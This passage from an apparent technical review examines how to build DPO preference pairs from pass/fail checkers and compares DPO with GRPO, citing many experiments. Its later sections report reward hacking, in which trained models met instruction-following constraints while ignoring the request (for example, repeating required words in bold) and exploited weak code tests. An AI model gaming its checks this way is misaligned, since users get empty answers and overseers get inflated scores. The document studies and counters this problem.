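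$$\eta \log(N\eta) + (1-\eta)\log\frac{1-\eta}{1-1/N},$$

which for large $N$ grows like $\eta \log N$. Raising a correct answer to a probability of one half costs nothing if it already had that probability ($N=2$), 0.41 if it started at one in eight and 0.73 if it started at one in sixteen. In their measurements on Llama-3.1-8B, the divergence rose from 0.0031 with $N=2$ to 0.0071 with $N=16$. But the run with $N=16$ also had three times as many pairs to train on, which could account for some of the difference.

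The number of pairs rose by a factor of 3.1 from $N=2$ to $N=16$, which fits the yield formula. The yield of a prompt that the model passes half the time can only double over that range, so many of the additional pairs must have come from prompts that it nearly always fails or nearly always passes.

Accuracy after training supports small samples less strongly. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on the five sets of mathematics problems. All runs used DPO without a long reasoning phase before the answer.

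| Samples per prompt | Pairs, Llama 8B | Llama 8B | Llama 8B, 5,000 pairs | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,246 | 21.7 | 21.3 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 33.7 |
| 4 | 9,692 | 21.1 | 21.3 | 57.5 | 56.5 | 34.5 |
| 8 | 13,224 | 20.6 | 21.4 | 57.3 | 56.9 | 35.5 |
| 16 | 16,241 | 20.7 | 21.4 | 57.8 | 56.9 | 36.3 |
| PACE | 6,197 | 22.2 | 21.9 | 57.5 | 57.6 | 34.1 |

Llama did slightly worse with more samples. The two larger Qwen models did about equally well or slightly better, and the smallest improved steadily up to 16 samples, where it scored 2.2 points higher than with PACE. When every Llama run had exactly 5,000 pairs, the number of samples made no difference in the reported figures, although Rao and colleagues describe a decline at $N=16$. The better argument for PACE is that on Llama and Qwen3-4B it took about a fifth of the processing time of $N=16$, with similar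 or higher accuracy.

An experiment with corrupted labels also complicates the case for small samples. Rao and colleagues replaced 20% of the reference answers with "0". As they had predicted, the search matched the false label more often with 16 samples (28.1% of the corrupted problems) than with two (4.3%). Yet after four rounds of training, the two-sample model had fallen to 12.7% accuracy, while the 16-sample model was still at 19.1% and PACE reached 20.4%. They attributed the two-sample model's low accuracy to too few useful pairs.

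Sampling more than two answers also helps a developer who wants to select pairs for variety, because they need several passing answers to the same prompt to choose from. In the odd-number example, two samples include method B only 23% of the time, against 66% for eight. Without selection for variety, method B's share of the pairs over many prompts is the same with two samples as with eight.

### Balancing length

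The log probabilities in the DPO loss are sums over tokens, so if chosen answers are nearly always longer than rejected ones, the model can lower the loss by writing longer answers, whether or not they are better. Rejected answers can just as easily be the longer ones, because a model often keeps writing after its reasoning goes wrong.

A developer can check for this by comparing the average lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, and by calculating the share of pairs in which the chosen answer is longer. If the two groups differ in length, the mildest fix is to pair each passing answer with the failing answer closest to it in length. A stricter one is to drop every pair in which one answer is more than, say, 1.5 times as long as the other.

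A fixed limit on the length ratio can remove a whole method from the data. Suppose the two method A answers have 110 and 120 tokens, the method B answer has 40, and the failing answers have between 90 and 150. With a limit of 1.5, every pair with an A answer is kept and every pair with the B answer is dropped, so the rule removes method B because its answer is short. Matching by closest length would have kept it. Before applying a length rule, it is worth checking which passing answers it would remove.

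### Whole answers or single steps

A failing answer is often mostly right. Suppose a solution pairs the odd numbers correctly but counts 24 pairs instead of 25 and gets 2400. If this is the rejected answer, DPO lowers the probability of its correct opening along with that of the miscount. But if the chosen answer starts with exactly the same words, the terms for the shared part cancel in the loss, and only the text after the answers diverge receives a training signal.

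Step-level pairs make use of this. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a recipe for a model that operates a web browser. An automatic guardrail passes or fails every action. The developer groups the recorded actions by web address, page content and goal, then pairs every passing action with every failing action in the same group. In one pair, the preferred action might set a priority field to "High" and the rejected action might set it to "Low", with everything else the same. Verma says that pairing whole runs instead lowers the success rate by about 6.5%, but takes the figure from work on another method, TGPO.

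Recorded runs rarely pass through identical situations unless the task is quite constrained. *Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) creates such situations deliberately. It returns a simulated software environment to a saved state, samples alternative decisions from the model, continues the run from each, and uses a program's check of the outcome to choose the preferred decision. DPO then trains the model only on the turns that differ. On three tool-use benchmarks, this raised a 30-billion-parameter model's scores from 85.1 to 88.2 (τ²-bench), from 60.6 to 62.8 (the multi-turn part of BFCL v4), and from 52.8 to 56.2 (MCP-Atlas). These gains are relative to the model before DPO, so they don't show that step-level pairs are better than whole-run pairs.

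Judging a step by its outcome introduces errors even if the checker is perfect. Suppose a good decision leads to success 60% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, and each gets one continuation. The good decision succeeds and the bad one fails in 48% of cases, while the reverse happens in 8%. One in seven of the pairs from these cases would therefore have the bad decision as the preferred one. Running several continuations per decision reduces this error but takes more compute. A guardrail that judges the step directly avoids it, but only if the guardrail can identify a good step.

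The first line of a solution may determine which method it uses. If the continuation from method B's opening happens to contain an arithmetic slip and the one from method A's doesn't, a step-level pair trains the model to avoid starting with B. Step-level pairs focus the training signal on a smaller part of the solution, which helps correct a local mistake but can also directly discourage a valid method.

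### A score that selects well can build poor pairs

Many recipes add a score to the pass-or-fail verdict so that they can use the best answer as chosen and the worst as rejected. The score that is best at picking good answers is not necessarily the best for building pairs, because selection depends only on which answer ranks first, while a pair also depends on which ranks last. Suppose two scores rank the same answer first, but one ranks a blank answer last and the other ranks a solution with a single slip last. Both are equally good for selection, but pairs built with the first train the model not to give blank answers, while pairs built with the second train it to avoid the slip.

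Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, tested this directly with DPO. In their engine task, an output succeeds only if it is feasible and meets a mass requirement. A learned critic scores each output separately for feasibility and mass. They built 4,000 pairs with each of several ranking rules, drawing on the same pool of outputs, then trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on each set. Before training, the model succeeded on about 2.6% of its draws.

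| Rule for ranking outputs | Feasibility contrast | Mass contrast | Success per draw | Success of the pick from 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility as a gate, then mass | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.311 | 0.758 |
| Feasibility plus mass | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.134 | 0.596 |
| 0.005 × feasibility plus mass | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.258 | 0.571 |
| 0.1 × feasibility plus mass | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.312 | 0.770 |

The contrast columns show how much better the chosen outputs were than the rejected ones in feasibility and mass. The final evaluation was the same for all the trained models, including the rule for picking one output from 16.

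The plain sum did worst per draw because its pairs differed in feasibility but hardly at all in mass. This alone does not prove the point about selectors, because the plain sum is also a poor selector. On outputs from a trained model, it captured only a tenth of the possible gain from picking among 16. The weight of 0.005 is a better test, because validation had singled it out as the best for picking the top output. Its pairs gave 0.571 in the last column, against 0.758 for the gate, although Cieślak and Łubiński had registered a prediction that the two would be within 0.04. These pairs had the opposite fault, differing greatly in mass but very little in feasibility. A weight of 0.1 balanced the two contrasts and matched the gate while sharing only 15% of its pairs, so quite different sets of pairs can work equally well.

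The effect is not universal. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, pairs from the sum and from the gate led to nearly the same success per draw, 0.647 and 0.642. In a preregistered test on pipelines for electrocardiogram data, the method Cieślak and Łubiński had proposed for choosing the weight failed to match the gate in any of three model families. In one of them, Phi, all three training runs with the proposed weight ended with at least 97% of readable outputs being the same program, which ignored the stated requirement. The runs with gate-built pairs kept between 79 and 113 distinct programs. The pool, the number of pairs and the training recipe were the same, so the choice of pairs caused the difference. We can infer little from one model family with a learned critic about how often this happens, but the result is direct evidence that DPO pairs alone can narrow a model drastically.

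### The eight answers as pairs

In ten of the fifteen possible pairs for the odd-number problem, the chosen answer uses method A, so a pair picked at random has a two-in-three chance of having A as its chosen method. If two failing answers are each paired with a randomly drawn passing one, the probability that B is the chosen method in at least one pair is 5/9. With the lengths supposed above, a length limit of 1.5 leaves ten pairs, and the chosen answer in all of them uses A.

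The chosen side is only half of the count, because the failing answers used methods too. Suppose three of them attempted A and two attempted B. Over all fifteen pairs, A is then chosen ten times and rejected nine times, while B is chosen five times and rejected six times. In general, if $s$ of a method's $m$ answers pass, and $P$ of all $N$ answers pass, the method is chosen $s(N-P)$ times and rejected $(m-s)P$ times. The difference is

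$$s(N-P) - (m-s)P = Ns - mP,$$

which is positive exactly when the method's own pass rate $s/m$ is above the overall pass rate $P/N$. Here A passes 40% of the time and B 33%, against 37.5% overall. These counts are only a rough guide to what training will do, since DPO acts on tokens and knows nothing of methods. But they suggest that pairing every pass with every failure favours the more reliable method on each prompt, and that a method can lose ground on a problem it has just solved.

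## Training on the pairs: loss functions and repeated rounds

After building the pairs, a developer has to choose a loss and decide how often to replace the pairs with new ones. Pang and colleagues tested both choices in 2024 with their method, Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization. The model they trained is long out of date, but their comparisons still show clearly what the loss and the repeated rounds each contribute.

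### Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization

They started from Llama-2-70B-Chat, a model with 70 billion parameters that Meta had already trained to follow instructions, and about 7,500 training problems from GSM8K. Each round had four steps:

1. Sample 30 solutions per problem from the current model. The temperature was 0.8 in the first two rounds and 1.3 in the last two, in the hope of still getting enough wrong answers.
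2. Compare each final answer with the known one. Add the dataset's human-written solution to the passing pool, so that this pool is never empty.
3. Form ten pairs per problem, leaving out problems without a failing solution and texts that are too long. This gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs.
4. Train the current model on the pairs, using a frozen copy from the start of the round as the reference model.

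The loss adds a likelihood term to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|},$$

where $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen answer. The new term is the SFT loss on the chosen answer, averaged over its tokens. They set $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ after trying several values of each.

| Training | GSM8K test accuracy, % |
|---|---|
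| None | 55.6 |
| SFT on the human-written solutions | 63.5 |
| SFT on the chosen answers (one round of STaR) | 65.2 |
| The same with twice the data | 66.9 |
| Plain DPO on the round-one pairs | 61.8 |
| Plain DPO after SFT on the chosen answers | 60.3 |
| DPO with the likelihood term, round one | 73.1 |
| The same with twice as many pairs | 74.8 |
| Round two | 78.0 |
| Round three | 81.1 |
| Round four | 81.6 |

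Plain DPO and the first round used the same pairs and the same starting model, so the likelihood term accounts for the 11.3-point difference between them. Running SFT on the chosen answers before plain DPO did not help, so the term apparently has to be applied during DPO. The 7.9-point gap between STaR and the first round comes from also using the failing answers. SFT on the chosen answers alone raised the likelihood of the failing answers almost as much as that of the chosen ones.

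Two rounds scored 3.2 points higher than one round with twice as many pairs, which suggests that sampling again from the improved model helps. This comparison is less well controlled, because each round could run for up to 5,000 steps, so two rounds allowed more training.

The method also worked on two other datasets. On MATH, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 20.8% over three rounds, while plain DPO stayed at 12.4%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 86.7%, and plain DPO reached 82.8%. Plain DPO therefore sometimes improves accuracy, even when the pairs come from a correctness check that a quarter of random guesses would pass.

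The gains on GSM8K shrank from 17.5 points in the first round to 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 in the next three. Every round used the same problems, and the model learns little from problems it has already mastered. If it solves a problem 99% of the time, 30 samples contain a failing answer only 26% of the time. On ARC the supply of pairs fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 and then 5,000. The supply held up on GSM8K, probably helped by the higher temperature. But a wrong answer that appears only at temperature 1.3 may be a mistake that the model would not make in the test, where it always chose the most likely token. Training on a fixed set of problems also doesn't exercise skills that those problems don't require. Adding new problems is the obvious way to provide both more to learn from and a wider range of skills to practise.

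### How the chosen answer can become less likely

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 20%, the rejected answer 20%, and all other answers together 60%. The table shows two possible results of training.

| | Chosen | Rejected | All others | DPO loss, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.69 |
| Result 1 | 40% | 4% | 56% | 0.58 |
| Result 2 | 10% | 1% | 89% | 0.58 |

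In both results the chosen answer is ten times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss is the same. But in the second result the chosen answer has lost half of its probability, and the loss doesn't depend on which other answers gained that probability.

Training can end up there because the two answers share the model's parameters. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log probabilities. A DPO step moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$, so for a small step

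$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \propto g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2.$$

The gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers grows by $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. The chosen answer still becomes less likely whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. For example, if $\|g_w\|^2 = 1$, $\|g_l\|^2 = 2$ and $g_w \cdot g_l = 1.2$, the chosen answer's log-probability changes by −0.2 and the rejected answer's by −0.8. Near-identical answers make this worse because their gradients overlap heavily, so making one less likely also makes the other less likely.

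Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, called this likelihood displacement and derived a score that predicts it. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers, the score is $H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$. They tested it on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general preferences, by training on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher the score, the more the probability of the chosen answers fell. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict this drop. The drop depends on how similar the model's internal vectors for the two answers are, and comparing the answers' wording is a poor substitute for measuring that. Pairs with high scores also tended to have longer rejected answers, since a longer answer adds more terms to $H_l$, which is another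 reason to balance the lengths.

Displacement can be harmless or serious, depending on where the probability goes. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" on a single prompt, the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to other spellings of the same word. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely. In a larger test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests more often, using pairs in which both answers were refusals over 70% of the time. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented this drop, and raised the refusal rate more than adding a likelihood term did.

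None of those pairs came from a correctness check. In checker-built data, a comparable case might be a pair of wrong answers, one of which passed by mistake. Displacement could also reduce variety without reducing accuracy. Suppose a correct solution by method B is paired with an attempt at B that squares 50 wrongly. If training makes both less likely and method A more likely, the model still gets 2500, but it uses B less often even though the chosen solution used B.

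### What the likelihood term fixes

The likelihood term adds a pull of $\alpha/|y_w|$ towards the chosen answer. At the start of training, DPO's own pull is $\beta/2$, or 0.05 with the settings above, and the extra pull is 0.01 for a 100-token answer. In the gradient example, DPO would change the chosen answer by $0.05 \times (-0.2) = -0.01$ and the extra term would change it by $+0.01$, so the two cancel. The extra pull persists after the pair is well separated, when DPO's pull has faded. In Pang and colleagues' GSM8K runs, the log probability of the chosen answers fell under plain DPO and rose with the term.

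Later evidence is less favourable. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, added the term to DPO on mathematics with frequently refreshed answers and saw no benefit. Their explanation is that the chosen answers were losing little log probability without it. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K with plain DPO and 19 variants, five times each. No variant was significantly better than plain DPO after correction for multiple comparisons. ORPO and DPO-Positive, which both help keep the chosen answer's likelihood up, scored highest, at 4.1 and 3.9 points above plain DPO. With only five runs per method and so much variation in scores, the test could easily have missed a real gain of that size.

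A sensible default is to run plain DPO briefly while recording the chosen answers' log probability, and to add the term if it falls.

### Why ranking accuracy is a poor guide

Developers often monitor DPO by the share of unseen pairs in which the model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) compared this ranking accuracy with the quality of the models' answers. It trained Llama-2 models on UltraFeedback in 17 runs with different losses and settings, then used two public reward models to compare each trained model's answers to 300 unseen prompts with the base model's. Runs with higher ranking accuracy tended to beat the base model less often, with rank correlations of −0.78 and −0.79 for the two reward models.

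The cause they identified is a shift in the model's internal vectors that is nearly the same for chosen and rejected answers. Because the shift barely changes the difference between the two answers' scores, the loss does little to restrain it. In the worst runs, the shift made one token so likely that the model repeated that token endlessly, while ranking accuracy stayed high.

The pairs in *ECHO* expressed general preferences, not checker verdicts. Plain DPO did well on them, winning 68% of comparisons, and 66% after three times as much training. The runs that collapsed used a loss that averages log probabilities over tokens and keeps widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers until it reaches about 42 natural-log units per token. Plain DPO sums log probabilities over the whole answer, so with answers of about 180 tokens it has nearly stopped widening the gap at 0.3 units per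 token. By the same formula, that figure would rise to 2.5 for a 20-token answer, such as a short database query. This is close to the figure for SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, whose runs from base models won at most 13% of comparisons. *ECHO* did not test whether short checker-built pairs are at risk, but its results are reason enough not to choose a checkpoint by ranking accuracy. A developer with a checker can instead measure directly how many new answers are correct.

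### Pairs against RLVR on the same problems

With pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO is already a method of pairs in a sense. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) shows this for groups of any size. If $m$ of $K$ answers pass and $n$ fail, the GRPO update without its usual clipping is

$$\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\,\big(\bar g_{\text{pass}} - \bar g_{\text{fail}}\big),$$

where the bars denote average gradients over the passing and failing answers. This equals an average over all pairs of one passing and one failing answer. As *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* puts it in a theorem, DPO has the same form and differs only in the positive weight that it gives each pair.

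Lanchantin and colleagues separated the effect of the loss from that of training on fresh answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NuminaMath, a large collection of mathematics problems, with an answer-matching checker. For DPO, they varied how many training steps passed before they gave the latest parameters to the copy of the model that wrote the answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent. AMC23 is a small set of competition problems.

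| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| DPO, answers sampled once before training | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO, copy updated every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO, copy updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| DPO, copy updated every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Fresh answers raised MATH-500 accuracy by 3.5 to 5.2 points over fixed pairs. The methods that used fresh answers differed from one another by about as much as the standard errors, which were 1.1 to 1.3 points on MATH-500 and about 5 on AMC23. Updating the copy every 100 steps was enough to get these gains. Using every combination of passing and failing answers, instead of one random pair per problem, made no substantial difference. These results all come from one model with 8 billion parameters, so DPO and GRPO may not perform equally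 well elsewhere.

Narrowing is still a concern with fresh pairs. In every DPO and GRPO run with fresh answers, the entropy of the next-token distribution fell substantially, as the model concentrated its probability on fewer tokens. The run with fixed pairs showed no such fall, but its measurement used the old answers and could not have detected one.

Two comparisons from 2026 suggest that model size matters. In Li's experiments on GSM8K, the 1.5-billion-parameter model started at 31.2% and reached 58.0% with a version of GRPO, 54.4% with SFT on the dataset's solutions and 49.1% with DPO on fixed pairs. The GRPO run took about six times as long as SFT. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 83.9% with DPO and 76.4% with SFT, but Li did not run GRPO at that size.

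In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained models to judge code by picking the one fully correct program from a list of two to five. Sampling from the current model mattered most for small judges. At 14 billion parameters, DPO on pairs sampled in advance was competitive with GRPO and used less than a fifth of the compute. Judging code is a different skill from writing it, so this is only indirect evidence about models that solve problems.

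Comparisons like these can also mistake an effect of the data for an effect of the algorithm. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) points out that GRPO in effect filters its prompts, and the paper therefore compares GRPO with SFT on passing outputs, using the same prompts and the same number of sampled answers for both. Pair building applies the same filter, so DPO is a fairer comparison for GRPO than SFT on unfiltered data is.

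### When to use which

Pairs are the better choice when checking is slow or expensive, as with a test suite that takes an hour to run, because a developer can store the verdicts and reuse them. They are also useful when a model could learn to trigger the checker's errors, since someone can inspect the pairs before training starts. Training on pairs also needs less hardware, because a DPO step holds two answers per prompt in memory, while GRPO usually holds a larger group. But training on a single fixed set gives lower accuracy than sampling again for new pairs, so developers should budget for at least a second round of sampling.

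RLVR makes more sense when the checker is fast and hard to fool and the developer has enough compute to sample throughout training. Going by the results above, the case for it is stronger with a small model. A developer who already has a working DPO set-up could instead refresh the pairs every hundred steps or so. This lets the developer sample many answers in parallel while training continues.

*Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (2025) puts RLVR after DPO, as the Tülu and Olmo recipes do. Its stated reason is that a fixed dataset limits what DPO can teach.

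### Signs to watch during training

The log probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers should be plotted separately, because the gap between them looks healthy in both results of the earlier example. Including a few hundred pairs that are not used for training helps. If the chosen answers' log probability and accuracy fall together, the likelihood term is the first thing to try. The next is to remove pairs with a high displacement score or a much longer rejected answer.

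Answer length can change abruptly during training. When Lanchantin and colleagues ran DPO on mathematics with fresh answers and a fixed reference model, the answers became drastically shorter and validation scores fell. They suspected that the lengths had two peaks, one very short and one very long, so a histogram is more informative than an average. Updating the reference model along with the copy that generates the answers made this collapse less likely. However, the loss then no longer keeps the model close to its original state, and all-or-nothing labels already weaken that constraint within a round. Pang and colleagues' method also lacks a constraint to the original model, since each round uses the previous round's model as its reference.

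Accuracy on unseen problems should determine when to stop training. Pang and colleagues set aside 1,000 training problems, used them to choose the number of steps, and then retrained with those problems included. Test problems from a different source are also worth adding. In Li's comparison of five methods on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the best and worst were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K, the dataset used for training, but 0.5 points apart on MATH.

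## Using the evaluation's checker for training

The most convenient checker for building pairs is often the code that will later grade the model. Training and evaluation can overlap in several ways. In the odd-number example, a developer might train on the exact question that appears in the test. The developer might instead train on other questions, such as the sum of the odd numbers from 1 to 199, and use the same answer-matching code to grade both training and test answers. Or the test might use new questions and have a mathematician read each solution, so that training and test share only the idea of what a correct solution is.

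Sharing the evaluation's checking code with training is much easier to defend than sharing its questions, which lets a model memorise answers. The code already exists, it takes almost no compute to run, and training with it targets exactly what the evaluation measures. But the score is then no longer independent evidence, because the evaluation also rewards any mistake that training rewarded. Such mistakes show up only under a held-out checker, meaning one that nobody has used to build pairs, give rewards or choose a checkpoint.

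### From IFEval to IFBench

Instruction following is one area where an evaluation's code has become a training signal. IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, has 541 prompts that each combine a request with one to three constraints, such as a maximum number of sentences or a word that must appear. The constraints come from 25 templates, and a short Python function checks each one. The functions need no reference answer, so developers can add constraints to any request to create a nearly unlimited number of training prompts, and many have done so. By 2025, even some models with 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval.

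Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, built IFBench to test whether this skill carries over to other constraints. It adds 58 new kinds of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, to 300 unpublished user requests. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of the leading models at the time, scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues chose the new constraints to be challenging, so the low scores alone don't establish their conclusion that most models overfit the 25 old kinds.

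Their training experiments are better evidence. They wrote 29 more kinds of constraint for training, called IFTrain, and trained models with GRPO, using the checking functions as the reward. Adding more of IFEval's own kinds of constraint to the training mix raised IFEval scores but made little difference on IFBench. Even the numbers inside a constraint mattered. When training prompts allowed 20 to 40 sentences and test prompts allowed 1 to 20, the model scored lower on IFEval than when the ranges matched. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the matching range, and often better. Part of what the model learns is therefore specific to the constraints it trained on.

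They also compared DPO with GRPO using the same 31,751 prompts and checking functions. For DPO, they sampled responses from five other models, then paired a response that met every constraint with one that did not. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model met the constraints.

| Starting model | Further training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
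| Tülu 3 after SFT | None | 72.8 | 20.7 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | DPO | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | GRPO | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | None | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | DPO | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | GRPO | 89.7 | 30.6 |

GRPO scores higher than DPO in every comparison, but most of its lead is on IFEval, whose constraints were in the training mix. Starting from the DPO model, the lead is 10 points on IFEval and 1.3 points, or about four prompts, on IFBench. GRPO also had an advantage unrelated to the loss, because it used outputs from the model being trained, while DPO used fixed pairs from other models. Lanchantin and colleagues found that fixed pairs lowered mathematics scores by several points.

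The pairs also skewed towards easy prompts. Depending on the model, only 6% to 26% of responses met every constraint, and the models tended to succeed on the same prompts. Of the prompts they got fully right, 54% had one constraint and 2% had five. The final GRPO model scored 44.6% on IFBench, against 30.6% for the GRPO run in the table. The loss of hard prompts is one possible reason for the gap.

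Pyatkin and colleagues recommend training on many kinds of constraint, with wide ranges of values and several constraints per prompt. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. They also recommend adding a second reward for answer quality, because the checking functions do not measure it.

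### Passing the check without answering the request

One of their training prompts asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most. It also required the answer to include certain words and some highlighted text, and to be at least 972 words long. The trained model ignored the question and kept repeating the required words in bold. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges general chat answers, the final GRPO model scored 21.3, down from 33.5 before training.

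To counter this, a second GRPO run added a learned reward model. A response that met some constraints gained a point if the reward model scored it above 7, and lost half a point otherwise. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score was only 30, compared with 44.6 for training on the constraints alone. The run stopped at 1,100 steps, so longer training might have narrowed this difference.

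Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found the same problem in much stronger models. They ran frontier models on IFBench and had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rate from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the request, ignoring the constraint. Models that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers. All the models they compared answered well without a constraint, and those with the highest constraint scores lost the most quality when one was added. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 for its answer to one request without a constraint. When told to include exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which met the constraint but scored 2.00 for quality.

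Some loss of quality is unavoidable, since it may be hard to write a good answer that contains exactly five numbers. Comparing different models also can't show that training caused the difference. Yoon and colleagues therefore compared public checkpoints of three OLMo 3 models before and after their RLVR stage. In all three, constraint scores were higher and quality was lower after RLVR, although that stage also trained other skills.

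To isolate the cause, they trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without a reasoning phase, and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after DPO. With GRPO and only the constraint checks, the average share of IFBench prompts satisfied rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. When a response went from failing the check to passing it, quality fell by 2.05 points on average. Quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had already passed before training, so meeting more constraints doesn't fully explain the loss.

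Their explanation starts from Bayes' rule. For a request $x$ and constraints $c$, the probability of a response $y$ is

$$p(y \mid x,c) \propto p(c \mid x,y)\; p(y \mid x).$$

The reward uses the checker as a proxy for the first factor, whether the response meets the constraints, but has no term for the second, how plausible the response is as an answer to the request. Adding a bonus for responses to which the reference model assigns high probability given the request alone failed, because endlessly repeated phrases also get high probability.

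The paper's method, CALIF, gives the bonus only to responses whose average log probability per token, given the request alone, falls within a band. Before training, the reference model writes one response with the constraints and one without, and their averages set the lower and upper ends of the band, respectively. During training, a response below the band earns the ordinary reward for its constraints. A response inside the band earns 0.1 more if it meets at least one constraint, and a response above the band earns nothing. The table shows the results for the smallest model.

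| Reward during GRPO, Qwen3-1.7B | Constraints met, % | Quality, 1–10 | Average length, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraint checks only | 41.4 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Checks plus a bonus for likely text | 36.8 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7 | 3.51 | 780 |

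Across all five settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction to 34.6% and left quality at 4.59. This preserved quality but lost more than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction. A stronger KL penalty did worse, and the penalty strength that fully preserved the smallest model's quality raised its constraint score by less than a point.

The more familiar alternative is to use a judge in the reward. Yoon and colleagues tested two judges, giving them the same instructions as the judge in their quality evaluation. With the stronger judge, the Tülu model scored 5.43 for quality, compared with 5.23 with CALIF. But CALIF did better on all nine measures from three other instruction-following benchmarks. The judge reward probably improved the model on that particular quality score because training and evaluation used the same judge instructions, which is the same problem as training with the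 evaluation's checker.

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) confirmed with another model that answers shrink. Training Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain with GRPO raised its IFBench score by 16 points in 180 steps, but also shortened its median response to validation prompts from 114 words to 28.5. Its scores on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, two benchmarks whose checks also cover content, fell by 1.8 and 0.8 points.

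Their fix adds content requirements to the constraints. Each training prompt asks for a document on a given topic, and a model judge checks whether each section contains the required content. The answers stayed a normal length. The model gained 39.9 points on their own benchmark, which uses the same task generator, scoring rules and judge as the training data. It gained 0.9 points on AdvancedIF and 0.3 on ComplexBench. The content checks evidently prevented damage, but there is little sign of general improvement on the outside benchmarks.

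*VERIF*, by Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), also combines the two kinds of check, using code for length, format and keywords and a reasoning model for style and content. After GRPO with this reward, the Tülu 3 SFT model improved from 68.4% to 84.5% on IFEval and from 7.9 to 22.0 on AlpacaEval 2. A second model improved by a similar amount on IFEval but lost 1.1 points on AlpacaEval. The content check may not fully explain these results, because Peng and colleagues wrote most constraints by describing features of existing good responses, so the constraints rarely conflicted with the request.

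These answer-quality results all come from GRPO. Preference pairs built only from constraint checks have the same problem, because a chosen response can meet every constraint and still be a poor answer. With a fixed set of pairs, though, a developer can remove empty or evasive responses before training.

### Errors that training and test share

With program code, the usual shared error is a weak test suite. If a share $a$ of a model's programs are correct, the measured score is

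$$s = a\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-a)\,\text{FPR}.$$

Suppose half the programs are correct both before and after training, the tests never fail a correct one, and the share of wrong programs that pass rises from 10% to 30%. The score rises from 55% to 65% even though the model writes no more correct programs than before. Testing on new problems doesn't reveal this if their tests have the same kind of gap, because scores on the training problems and the new ones rise together, as they would if the model had really improved.

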